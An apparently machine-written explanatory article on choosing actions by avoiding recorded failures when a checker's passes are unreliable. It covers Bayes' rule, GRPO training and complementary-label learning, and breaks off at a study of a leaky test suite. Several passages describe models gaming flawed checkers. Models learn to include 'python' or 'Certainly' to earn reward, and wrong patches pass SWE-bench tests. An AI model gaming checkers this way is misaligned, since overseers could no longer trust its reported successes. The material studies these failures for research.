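# Learning from negative outcomes alone: choosing actions by avoiding known failures when success signals are unreliable

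## The problem: unreliable success signals and usable failure records

An agent that learns from negative outcomes alone chooses actions by avoiding what has failed, and gives no extra weight to what seemed to work. Ordinary trial-and-error learning uses both kinds of outcome, favouring actions that earned a reward and dropping those that did not. This works well when reports of success are true, but in many settings they are less reliable than reports of failure, even when both come from the same source. For example, a program that gives one wrong answer on a required input is broken, but a program that has handled three inputs correctly may still fail on the fourth. The idea appears in software testing and, more recently, in training language models for mathematics and code.

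### A coding agent and a partial test suite

An *agent* is anything that picks actions and observes what follows from them. For example, an agent that repairs software might have to fix a faulty function in a calendar application. The function should return "true" for leap years and "false" for all other years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. So 2000 and 2024 were leap years, but 1900 was not.

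Each *action* here is a proposed fix. The agent's *policy* is the rule or probability distribution it uses to pick its next action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every piece of code it could write. After each attempt, the agent runs a test suite that tries the years 2023, 2024 and 1900. The suite returns a *reward* of 1 if all three answers are right and 0 otherwise. The suite is the *checker*, the general name for whatever labels an attempt as passed or failed. A checker can also be a rule, a sensor, a person or another model. Papers often call it a "verifier".

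| Fix | Rule in the code | Result of the suite | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | True if the year divides by 4 | Fails on 1900 | Wrong |
| B | True if it divides by 4 and not by 100 | Passes | Wrong for 2000 |
| C | The full rule with both exceptions | Passes | Right |
| D | True for 2024, false for every other year | Passes | Wrong for every other leap year |

One failed test is enough to show that fix A is wrong, because no correct function can return "true" for 1900. Fixes B, C and D all earn the same reward. Nobody would want D, but an agent that looks only for passes can choose it as easily as C.

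The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra expressed this asymmetry in his maxim that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that this maxim is slightly overstated. If a function has a finite set of inputs, testing all of them proves it correct, and a smaller suite proves it correct on the inputs tested, but not on the rest. A suite that ran every year from 1 to 10,000 would distinguish fix C from fixes B and D over that whole range.

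A *one-sided checker* is reliable when it rejects a solution but not when it accepts one. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes three common kinds: public unit tests for code, format and domain constraints for logic puzzles, and a language model that searches a proposed solution for errors. The first two are one-sided by design if the checks are correct, because they test conditions that every right answer must meet. But a language model can reject a correct solution, so its false rejection rate has to be measured.

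### False passes, false rejections and the base rate

A *false pass* is a wrong attempt that the checker accepts, such as fix B or fix D. Its rate among wrong attempts is *a*. A *false rejection* is a right attempt that the checker fails, and its rate among right attempts is *b*. The literature usually calls these errors false positives and false negatives. The current leap-year suite produces no false rejections, but a fourth test that wrongly treated 2000 as an ordinary year would make it reject the correct fix C while still passing B.

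The third quantity is the *base rate*, *s*: the share of attempts that are right before any checking. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts with *s* = 0.2, *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.05 (invented figures). The checker passes 19 of the 20 right attempts and 20 of the 80 wrong ones. Only 19 of the 39 passes are therefore right, while 60 of the 61 failures are wrong. If the base rate rises to 0.8 and the checker stays the same, 76 of 81 passes are right, but only 15 of 19 failures are wrong. In this example, the checker's failures are more reliable than its passes when most attempts are wrong, and less reliable when most are right.

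False rejections are also a real problem. A checker that compares answers character by character may reject "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, cites one study in which language models wrote tests for software repairs, and 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. How far a recorded failure can be trusted therefore depends partly on who wrote the check.

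### Where unreliable rewards come from

Real test suites have gaps like those in the invented example above. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software repairs, in which an automated attacker searched for known-wrong patches that the tests would accept. It found one on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Because the attacker was looking for gaps, this figure measures how often they exist, not how often an ordinary agent would exploit them. However, agents in training also search for reward, so this distinction is only partly reassuring.

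Machines that act in the physical world have the same problem with noisy sensors. A robot arm might learn from a pressure sensor whether it is holding a parcel. If electrical noise flips one reading in twenty, the errors are *random*. They fall on good and bad grips alike, and enough repeated trials will average them out. If the sensor also reads "held" whenever the gripper closes on its own fingers, that error is *systematic*, because it depends on a property of the action, and the arm can learn to grip nothing at all. In Gupta and Joshi's synthesis, random errors mostly slow learning, while false passes that a policy can learn to trigger can halt or ruin it, sometimes from a low initial error rate.

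An agent that judges its own work has no independent source to correct it. One common method has a language model answer the same question many times and counts the majority answer as right. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run of this kind in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to about 0.48 within roughly 260 steps. The reward kept rising throughout, so it gave no sign of this decline.

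Rewards can also go out of date, because either the world or the agent changes. A fix that passes in March may rely on a library that its maintainers withdraw in June, or the agent may change so that its checker no longer judges it reliably. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% once a stronger model was producing them, so *a* rose from 0.32 to 0.83. That measurement comes from outside reinforcement learning, and it is still a hypothesis that checkers with an answer key decay in the same way.

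### Two ways to use the same log

A *failure record* is stored information that an action, or a sequence of actions, failed in a given situation. An agent that leaves out the situation may store something false. For example, "fix A is wrong" is false for an application that handles only dates from 1901 to 2099, because the only century year in that range, 2000, is a leap year.

Suppose the agent has tried fixes A and B and logged one failure and one pass. The same fault then appears in a second application. The policy currently gives A a 40% chance, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. The agent can use the log in two ways.

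*Imitation of successes* raises the chance of actions recorded as successful. If the agent doubles the weight of B and rescales the total to 100%, the chances become roughly 31% for A, 46% for B, 15% for C and 8% for D. *Avoidance* lowers the chance of actions with a failure record, without favoring recorded successes. If the agent removes A and rescales, the chances become 50% for B, 33% for C and 17% for D.

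B, a recorded success, ends up with a higher probability under avoidance than under imitation. Probabilities must add up to one, so avoidance redistributes what A loses to the remaining fixes in proportion to what they already had. B gets no bonus for having passed, so the odds between B and C stay at 3 to 2, whereas imitation moves them to 3 to 1. The correct fix therefore becomes more likely under avoidance and less likely under imitation. This depends on B's pass having been false. If B had been the correct fix, avoidance would have ignored useful evidence.

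Avoidance also depends heavily on the starting policy. A's failure is no evidence that C is better than D, so the agent prefers C only because it already did. If the starting policy had given C zero probability, ruling out failures would never have led the agent to choose it.

### Where a failure record can act

The simplest place to record failures is a list that the agent checks before acting. If the policy proposes a fix that has already failed, the agent discards it and draws another. The policy itself doesn't change, so deleting an entry makes the action available again immediately. But the list covers only the exact actions on it. A programmer can write the same fix in a dozen ways, and comparing text will catch only the recorded version.

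A failure can instead change the policy's *weights*, the numbers that determine how likely it is to choose each action. In a small agent, these may be a short table with one preference per action. A language model has billions of weights, and changing them in response to one action also changes the probability of similar actions, which is harmful unless those actions share the same fault. Such a change is also much harder to reverse than adding a line to a list.

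For language models the main way of turning check results into weights is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Reinforcement learning in general means learning by trial and error to obtain more reward, and "verifiable" means that a program computes the reward automatically, by comparing a final answer with a key or by running code against tests. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and the checker gives each a reward *r* of 1 or 0. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used version, the training program then scores each answer against its group:

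score = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If 2 answers out of 8 pass, the mean is 0.25, each pass scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 8 pass or all 8 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The scores depend only on the checker's verdicts, so a false pass receives the same +1.73 as a true one.

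This procedure mixes imitation with avoidance. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They gave right answers a reward of +1 and wrong answers −1, which makes the training objective the sum of one term for right answers and one for wrong answers. Training on the first term alone is *positive sample reinforcement* (PSR), which raises the probability of right answers and closely resembles ordinary training on good examples. Training on the second alone is *negative sample reinforcement* (NSR), which only lowers the probability of wrong answers. PSR is thus a way to imitate successes by changing the model's weights, and NSR is a way to avoid failures by the same means. In both cases the model generates the answers during training, so the set of failures changes as the model does.

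The third place is the *context* of a language model, the text it reads before it answers. After fix A fails, the agent might save the note "Checking divisibility by 4 alone is not enough; 1900 came out as a leap year" and add it to the context the next time the fault appears. The note doesn't change the model's weights, so its influence ends when it leaves the context. Unlike an entry in an exclusion list, a note can include a reason, which might help the model work out the exception for century years. But the model may not follow the note, so it only makes fix A less likely, by an amount that is hard to know in advance, whereas an exclusion list blocks fix A every time the text matches.

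### Two meanings of "negative reinforcement"

The phrase "negative reinforcement" in the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper has an older meaning in psychology that is close to the opposite. For B. F. Skinner, the psychologist whose work established the terms, both positive and negative reinforcement make behaviour more likely, and "negative" refers to removing something, not to discouraging behaviour. *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 5* defines a positive reinforcer as something that strengthens behaviour when it appears, like food or water, and a negative reinforcer as something that strengthens behaviour when it goes away, like a loud noise or an electric shock.

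*Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* (Heidenreich and Pedersen, 2026) discusses a tiger at Copenhagen Zoo that behaved aggressively towards a caregiver. When such behaviour reliably makes a person back away, the added distance reinforces it, and the animal does it more. This is negative reinforcement in Skinner's sense.

Machine-learning papers use the same words to mean penalising a wrong output so that it becomes less likely. The nearest term in psychology is *punishment*, which Skinner defined in *Recent Issues. Chapter 12* as presenting a negative reinforcer or removing a positive one. A reader who applies the psychological meaning to machine-learning papers will wrongly expect the penalised output to become more likely.

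When choosing actions from a log, "avoidance" means only making recorded failures less likely, whether or not anything unpleasant is involved. In animal training, the word means behaviour that keeps an unpleasant thing at a distance, such as an orangutan at Dublin Zoo refusing to enter a night holding area that it had come to associate with an aversive event.

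## What a recorded failure proves and how much it tells

A record of failures helps an agent only if the failed attempts were actually wrong and knowing this narrows the choice. The first condition can hold without the second, because an agent can be certain that one program is wrong and still have a million others to consider. Even a rather unreliable pass can narrow the choice more, by making one candidate in ten much more likely to be correct than the rest.

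### Bayes' rule for passes and failures

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared. Here the effect is the checker's verdict, and the cause is an attempt that was either right or wrong. Wrong attempts make up 1 − *s* of the total and pass at rate *a*. Right attempts make up *s* and pass at rate 1 − *b*. Dividing the wrong passes by all passes gives:

share of passes that are wrong = (1 − *s*) × *a* / ((1 − *s*) × *a* + *s* × (1 − *b*))

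The same reasoning applies to failures, which come from wrong attempts at rate 1 − *a* and from right attempts at rate *b*:

share of failures that are truly wrong = (1 − *s*) × (1 − *a*) / ((1 − *s*) × (1 − *a*) + *s* × *b*)

The table applies both formulas to 1,000 attempts in each of two invented cases: a hard task where few attempts are right and the checker is lenient, and an easy task where most attempts are right and the checker is strict.

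| | Hard task: *s* = 0.1, *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.02 | Easy task: *s* = 0.9, *a* = 0.02, *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right attempts that pass | 98 | 720 |
| Wrong attempts that pass | 90 | 2 |
| Wrong attempts that fail | 810 | 98 |
| Right attempts that fail | 2 | 180 |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 48% | 0.3% |
| Share of failures that are truly wrong | 99.8% | 35% |

In the hard task, an action recorded as a success is only slightly more likely than not to be correct, while one recorded as a failure is almost certainly wrong. In the easy task, about 65% of the recorded failures were actually correct, so an agent that avoided them would mostly discard good actions. Recorded successes are the better evidence in that task.

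Comparing the two formulas gives the point at which the advantage changes sides. Failures are the more reliable verdict when

(1 − *s*)² × *a* × (1 − *a*) > *s*² × *b* × (1 − *b*)

If the two error rates are equal, this happens whenever fewer than half of the attempts are right. The limit is about 68% for the lenient checker in the table and about 26% for the strict one. An agent can therefore cross the limit by improving, even if its checker doesn't change.

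*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes checkers with the same two error rates and adds the condition that *a* + *b* is below 1. A wrong attempt earns an average reward of *a* and a right one earns 1 − *b*, so the gap between them is 1 − *a* − *b*. When this gap is zero, right and wrong attempts pass equally often, and neither verdict is evidence of whether an attempt was right.

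Their model also assumes, as an approximation, that the rates are the same for every question and answer. This approximation can be poor. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without an answer key that rejected 0.6% of the right answers to the easiest quarter of its problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. Using an average *b* would make the failures on hard problems look far more trustworthy than they were.

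### Checks of necessary conditions

If a checker tests only conditions that every right attempt must meet, it never fails a right attempt (*b* = 0). Every attempt it fails is therefore wrong, whatever the base rate, but its false pass rate can still be high.

Xu and colleagues measured how this works out for two language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on five benchmarks:

- TACO, LiveCodeBench and CodeContests are collections of programming problems, and the checker runs only the public tests. CodeContests has an average of 1.9 public tests per problem, against 12 in the full suite. LiveCodeBench has 2.6 against 40.
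- ZebraLogic contains puzzles in which the solver uses clues to assign features to houses. The checker examines the format of the answer and whether its values are allowed, but ignores the clues.
- OlympiadBench contains competition problems, here in mathematics. The model that wrote the answer also checks it, with instructions to reject it only after finding a specific error that changes the result.

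In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for the 4B model and the second is for the 8B model. The last column is *a*.

| Benchmark | Failures that are truly wrong | Passes that are wrong | Wrong attempts that the checker misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 100% / 100% | 64.5% / 66.8% | 12.1% / 17.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 100% / 100% | 24.0% / 25.9% | 10.8% / 12.0% |
| CodeContests | 100% / 100% | 20.7% / 19.7% | 8.7% / 8.6% |
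| ZebraLogic | 100% / 100% | 73.0% / 77.5% | 65.2% / 43.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 95.8% / 97.4% | 46.3% / 44.4% | 87.5% / 91.2% |

These figures agree well with Bayes' rule. The 4B model solves CodeContests problems on 25.0% of single attempts. With *s* = 0.25, *a* = 0.087 and *b* = 0, the formula predicts that 20.7% of passes are wrong, as Xu and colleagues found. For LiveCodeBench it predicts 23.5%, and the measured share was 24.0%. The public tests for TACO miss only slightly more wrong programs, yet almost two-thirds of the 4B model's passes there are wrong. According to the formula, this is because only about 6% of its attempts are right.

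The 100% figures are less impressive than they look because Xu and colleagues judge correctness by the full test suite, which includes the public tests. A program that fails a public test therefore automatically counts as wrong, even if the test itself is faulty. The OlympiadBench figures are more informative in this respect because they are based on a separate answer key.

However, the models that checked their own answers recorded very few failures. Judging from the 4B model's figures, about half of its answers were wrong, but it rejected only about 6.5% of all its answers. Its passes were also nearly uninformative, since 46% of the answers it passed were wrong, compared with about 50% of all its answers. An agent that learned only from this checker would have mostly reliable failure records, but few of them.

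### Checkers that reject right answers

Many checkers demand more than the task does. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, selected because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of cases:

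- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of implementation and so rejected many working fixes. One problem concerned pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. A correct fix that used another name failed at once with an import error.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description had left out. One problem came from a change to SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, that had repaired three faults. The description mentioned one of them and the tests covered all three, so models often repaired the described fault correctly and failed anyway.
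- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 82 of 500, or 16%, would be faulty. But the higher figure may be more relevant to an agent that learns by avoidance, because most of its failure records come from problems it keeps failing.

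The audit also resembles the easy task in the first table in that models were already solving most problems, with a best published score of 80.9%. Faulty tests could therefore explain a large part of the remaining failures, but not all of them, because the faulty problems and the unsolved ones were not the same set. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included the required parameter, recalled from the software's release notes.

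OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are so strict that they reject correct programs, while others cover so little of the requested feature that incomplete programs pass. A test suite is therefore not necessarily a one-sided checker.

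Rules that compare a final answer with an answer key often have the opposite bias to public tests, because they reject right answers more than they accept wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that such rules accept are right, but the rules accept only 86% to 93% of right answers on average, and only 35% to 58% in general science. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one rule rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem, about 9% of the answers it rejected would be right if half of all attempts were right, and 48% would be if nine-tenths were. In another study in their survey, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were right, and most of these differed from the key in language, formatting or notation.

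Repeating an attempt gives little protection against this type of error, because a rule that rejects a right answer for its notation will reject it every time, so eight failures are no stronger evidence than one. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors on eight attempts at the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may account for part of this.

An agent's developers can estimate *b* by having a second checker review some of the rejected answers, as Cai and colleagues do with a small language model during training. In an invented example, a rule accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and the second checker reviews a random 40 of the rejected answers and overturns 6. This suggests that about 60 of the 400 rejections were wrong. If all 600 accepted answers were right, *b* is about 60/660, or 9%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the second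 checker.

### How much information a failure gives

Information theory measures uncertainty in *bits*, where gaining one bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Suppose that exactly one of ten candidate fixes is right and each is equally likely to be the right one. Identifying it takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits. With a perfect checker, a pass provides all 3.3 bits, while a failure leaves nine candidates and provides only log₂(10/9) ≈ 0.15 bits.

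Repeated failures can identify the right fix if the list of candidates is short and complete. If exactly one of ten candidates is right, nine failures identify it, and the ninth provides a whole bit of information because it decides between the last two. But a language model can write an enormous number of different programs, and the failure of one gives almost no information unless it also counts against similar programs.

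When success is common, a failure gives more information than a success. Suppose an application has stopped working after ten library updates, exactly one of which caused the problem, and the agent tests each update separately. A failure identifies the faulty update and supplies 3.3 bits, while a pass clears one update and supplies 0.15. With a perfect checker, the rarer outcome always gives more information.

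Errors in the checker reduce these quantities by different amounts. The next table shows this for the error rates used earlier, assuming errors occur at random.

| | One right fix in ten (*a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.02) | One bad update in ten (*a* = 0.02, *b* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, perfect checker | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Failure, perfect checker | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Pass, checker with errors | 0.81 bits | 0.13 bits |
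| Failure, checker with errors | 0.13 bits | 0.33 bits |

In both cases the rarer verdict is less reliable but more informative. When one in ten candidate fixes is right, 48% of passes are wrong, but a pass still raises a candidate's probability of being right from 10% to 52%. A failure lowers it from 10% to 0.2%, so the agent learns less about the whole list from a failure than from a pass.

This is a real argument against ignoring passes, but it is weaker if false passes are not random, especially if an agent learns to produce wrong attempts that its checker accepts.

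### Learning from "not this class" labels

Image classification shows what an agent gives up by learning only from negative evidence. A classifier normally learns from labels that name the right class. Ishida, Niu and colleagues replaced these with *complementary labels*, each of which names one class the image does not belong to, in *Learning from Complementary Labels* (2017). Such labels are easier to collect, because a worker who sees a photograph of a dog can answer "Is this a bird?" faster than they can find the right class in a long list.

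Training usually minimises the *risk*, the average of a loss that is high when the classifier gives the true class a low score. Complementary labels don't include the true class, so the training program can't calculate this loss directly. It can still estimate the risk without bias if each label is equally likely to be any of the wrong classes. Ishida and colleagues' first formula worked only with certain loss functions. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, found a version for any loss. With *K* classes, the loss for the label "not *k*" is:

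(sum of the losses for all *K* classes) − (*K* − 1) × (loss for class *k*)

For example, suppose a photograph shows a dog, and the classifier's loss would be 2.0 if the true class were cat, 0.5 if it were dog and 1.0 if it were bird, for a total of 3.5. The label "not cat" gives 3.5 − 2 × 2.0 = −0.5, and "not bird" gives 3.5 − 2 × 1.0 = 1.5. Their average is 0.5, which is the loss for dog. This works for any number of classes because averaging over the wrong ones subtracts each of their losses once from the total, leaving only the loss for the true class.

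The formula is right on average, but a single label can give a negative loss, as "not cat" does here. A classifier can lower this loss by making the excluded class ever less likely, without getting better at recognising the true one. Ishida and colleagues saw this in an experiment with handwritten digits, where the estimated risk of a simple linear model fell below zero after about 100 passes through the data. Accuracy on new images peaked at about the same time and then declined. With a small neural network, the risk fell faster, and accuracy dropped significantly once the risk was negative. They therefore added a correction that prevents negative risk but introduces some bias.

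The amount of information in each label also matters. A complementary label supplies 0.58 bits when there are three equally likely classes and 0.15 bits when there are ten. In Ishida and colleagues' 2017 experiments with handwritten digits, accuracy was about 95% with three classes but 56% to 59% with ten.

They also compared complementary labels with ordinary ones, using *K* − 1 times as many complementary labels to compensate. On Waveform1, a dataset with three classes, complementary labels did about as well as ordinary ones, at 86.0% against 85.3%. On Pendigits, a dataset of pen-written digits with ten classes, they reached only 41.1% against 61.7%, even though there were nine times as many of them. Using both kinds gave 66.9%. All the ordinary labels were correct, and ignoring positive evidence does the most harm under that condition.

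An agent's failure log also differs from these datasets in how the failures are selected. The formula requires the excluded class to be a random choice among the wrong ones, but an agent tries the actions it already prefers, so applying the formula to its log would give a biased estimate. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (2023) replaces this requirement with a different assumption about how the labels arise.

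### Negative learning when labels are wrong

The case for negative evidence is stronger when many positive labels are false. In *NLNL*, Kim, Yim and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on data in which some labels were wrong, such as a dog labeled "car". Ordinary training would teach the network that the dog is a car. Each time the image comes up, their method, *negative learning*, picks a random class other than "car", such as "bird", and teaches the network that the image is not a bird.

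With ten classes and 40% of labels wrong, a "not this" label chosen at random from the other nine classes is false only 4.4% of the time. For it to be false, the original label must be wrong, which has a probability of 0.4, and the method must then pick the true class from the nine others, which has a probability of 1/9. This advantage shrinks with fewer classes and disappears with two, because excluding the other class is then the same as accepting the original label.

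Here, 40% is the share of labels that are actually wrong. In one of Kim and colleagues' noise settings, the random replacement label can be the true one, so a nominal noise rate of 30% makes only 27% of the labels wrong.

The "not this" label is wrong less often than the original label, but it carries less information. Under the same assumptions, it supplies only about 0.03 bits, compared with about 1.08 for the original. It also cannot add anything new, because it is chosen at random based on the original label. It helps by changing how the network learns. If the network gives the class in question a probability *p*, ordinary training uses the loss −log(*p*), which is very large when *p* is near zero. Negative learning uses −log(1 − *p*), which is almost zero when *p* is near zero. A false label therefore does less to undo what the network has learned from other images.

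The effect was visible on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With nominal noise of 30%, ordinary training first raised accuracy on clean test images, then lowered it as the network memorised the false labels. With negative learning, accuracy kept improving.

In Kim and colleagues' full method, negative evidence was useful largely because it identified which positive evidence to trust. After an initial stage of negative learning, they continued it only on images whose given label had a probability above 10%, and then returned to ordinary training on images where that probability was above 50%. By that stage, most false labels had low probabilities. In the same setting, the full method caught 96% of the false labels, and 94% of the labels it discarded were false.

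Later work addresses the remaining errors. *Joint Negative and Positive Learning for Noisy Labels* (2021) points out that wrongly excluding the true class does the most damage when the network already gives that class a high probability, because the loss is then large and pushes the network towards every other class. *Adaptive Integration of Partial Label Learning and Negative Learning* (2023) notes that such mistakes are more common when noise is high, and excludes a set of unlikely classes instead of one random class. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) applies negative learning only to images it has already identified as mislabelled.

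### A case where failures were not worth storing

If memory is limited, storing a failure also leaves less room for other information. *Adaptive coordination of working-memory and reinforcement learning in non-human primates* (Viejo, Girard and colleagues, 2017) analysed the behaviour of five monkeys that had to find the one rewarded target among four. After finding it, a monkey could repeat that choice for at least three more trials. A signal then marked the start of a new problem, and the rewarded target changed in 90% of cases.

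The researchers fitted computer models to the monkeys' choices and reaction times. The models combined a gradual learner, which kept a value for each target, with a short-term memory of individual trials. In one variant, a trial entered this memory only if its outcome was sufficiently better or worse than expected. The fitting process set the limits for entry and could have let failures in, but all the fitted models of this variant stored successes and left failures out.

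The researchers' explanation is that recalling a failure removes less uncertainty than recalling a success. With four equally likely targets, the first failure provides 0.42 bits of information and a success provides 2. A success also remained useful for several more trials, whereas the failures lost most of their value once the monkey found the target.

This evidence is indirect because it comes from models, not recordings of memory. The variant was among the best fits for only three of the five monkeys, and another variant, which did store failures, fit some of them better. The monkeys had also practised the task for thousands of trials and may have searched by habit. In Viejo and colleagues' earlier study of people doing a similar task, reaction times rose during the search, which fits the idea that people were recalling a growing list of wrong choices to avoid them.

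## Why repeating recorded successes can do worse than avoiding failures

Suppose an agent has tried every available action once, and each attempt either passed or failed. The actions that did not fail are the ones that passed, so avoiding failures and repeating successes leave the agent with the same actions to choose from.

An agent that avoids recorded failures and one that repeats recorded successes choose differently if some actions are untried, because only the first still considers those actions. Their choices also differ if the second agent takes a pass as a reason to repeat an action and the first ignores passes. The difference can grow over time, because repeating actions that passed gives them more chances to pass again.

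### Lucky successes

Suppose that 10 of 100 actions succeed 60% of the time and the other 90 succeed 10% of the time. An agent that tries each action once will record 15 successes on average, 6 from the good actions and 9 from the weak ones. Most of the recorded successes come from weak actions because there are so many of them. If the agent repeats one of the 15 at random, it will succeed only 30% of the time.

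Avoidance leaves the same 15 actions and so the same 30% success rate. If there are also 100 untried actions of the same mix, imitation still chooses from the 15 successes, but avoidance chooses from all 115 actions and succeeds only 17% of the time, because untried actions succeed 15% of the time on average. Imitation is therefore better for the next choice, as it is whenever right attempts pass more often than wrong ones. But an agent that imitates never reaches the ten good actions among the untried ones.

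The agent can also test its 15 successes again and drop those that fail. On average, this leaves 3.6 good actions and 0.9 weak ones, so 80% of the remaining actions are good. A further round raises this share to 96%. But by the end of the second round, the agent has dropped more than six of the ten good actions because each failed once.

Retesting works here because luck changes from one attempt to the next. If the nine weak actions were instead wrong programs that passed because of a gap in a test suite, all nine would pass again.

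### Random errors and the index J

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how checker errors affect a language model during training. It uses Youden's index, *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*, which is the gap between the pass rates of right and wrong answers in Cai and colleagues' model. *J* is 1 for a perfect checker and negative if wrong answers pass more often than right ones.

In the simplest version of their theory, *p* is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. Under GRPO's scoring, the average score of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With a learning rate of η, training changes *p* at the rate

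−η × (*J* / σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

Every factor except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of learning. If *J* is positive, *p* falls towards zero, and the checker's errors only slow the process. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a *J* of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. If *J* is negative, *p* rises until wrong answers dominate. If *J* is zero, training has no systematic effect.

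An experiment tested the theory by adding artificial errors to the rewards used to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python code. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

This result weakens the case against imitation. In the invented hard task with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.02, 48% of passes are wrong, yet *J* is 0.88. A model trained on those verdicts would still improve, because a right answer is almost ten times as likely to pass as a wrong one. However, GRPO also penalises failures, so the result doesn't show how well imitation alone would work.

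### How a false pass feeds on itself

A real test suite may always reject one wrong program and accept another. In the leap-year example, the agent writes fix A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. The tests always reject A and always accept B and D, so half of the wrong attempts pass. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, *J* is 0.5, so the agent should learn.

At first it does, by dropping A. But once A is gone, every wrong attempt passes, so *a* is 1 and *J* is 0. Only C is correct, but it earns the same reward as B and D. Rad and colleagues allow for such changes in the error rates, and note that their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

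Meanwhile, B gains on C. Each time B passes, training makes the agent more likely to write it again, which leads to more passes. Rad and colleagues describe this process for several right answers that compete on the same question. An answer's share of the total probability of right answers grows if it is larger than the sum of the squares of all the shares, and shrinks if it is smaller. The answer that was most likely at the start eventually displaces the others.

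The same calculation should apply to B, C and D, because their rewards are identical. Their shares are 50%, 33% and 17%, and the squares add up to 39%. B's share is above 39%, so it grows, while the share of C, the correct fix, shrinks.

Avoidance can't remove B either, because B never fails. But if the agent excludes only A, it still has a 33% chance of choosing C on each attempt, so five independent attempts have an 87% chance of including C. This is useful only if the agent can make several attempts and has a better way to recognise C among them, such as a fuller test suite.

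### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors in controlled experiments. The values of *a* and *b* stay constant during training when errors are random, but can change when errors are systematic, as the model learns to trigger or avoid them.

They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can calculate the true answer, they could start with a perfect checker, add one type of error at a time and measure each model's real accuracy throughout.

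| Error added to the checker | Effect on real accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false passes or random false rejections | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Rises, then stops at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | Rises, then stops at a lower level |
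| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | Falls to almost zero |

When the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

The two keywords had different effects because the models learned a way of answering along with each word. With "Certainly", they added the word at the start and still worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", they wrote Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number as its output. One model gave −33.054 for the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637. Such answers earned the full reward, and the models lost the ability to do the arithmetic.

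The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker passed very few wrong answers at the start. In another comparison, accuracy collapsed with a checker whose errors lay unevenly around the true answer, but only plateaued with a symmetric version that made strictly more errors.

The systematic false rejections did much less damage because the models could stop using the format that the checker rejected. Changing format would not help if the checker rejected every form of a right answer.

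Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, demonstrated the problem with a simpler method, closer to pure imitation. A search program tries answer templates, keeps those that earn a high reward, varies them and repeats. Ray gave it a deliberately faulty math checker that could take the first number in a response as the final answer. The final templates earned an average reward of 0.967, but a stricter checker accepted only 15.4% of them. When the stricter checker supplied the reward, the search reached 76.2% by both measures. These toy experiments didn't use a language model, so they show that repeating successes can amplify such faults, but not how often this happens in real training.

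### A test suite with natural gaps

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the gaps in an existing test suite instead of adding artificial errors. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses, fixing them before collecting the data.

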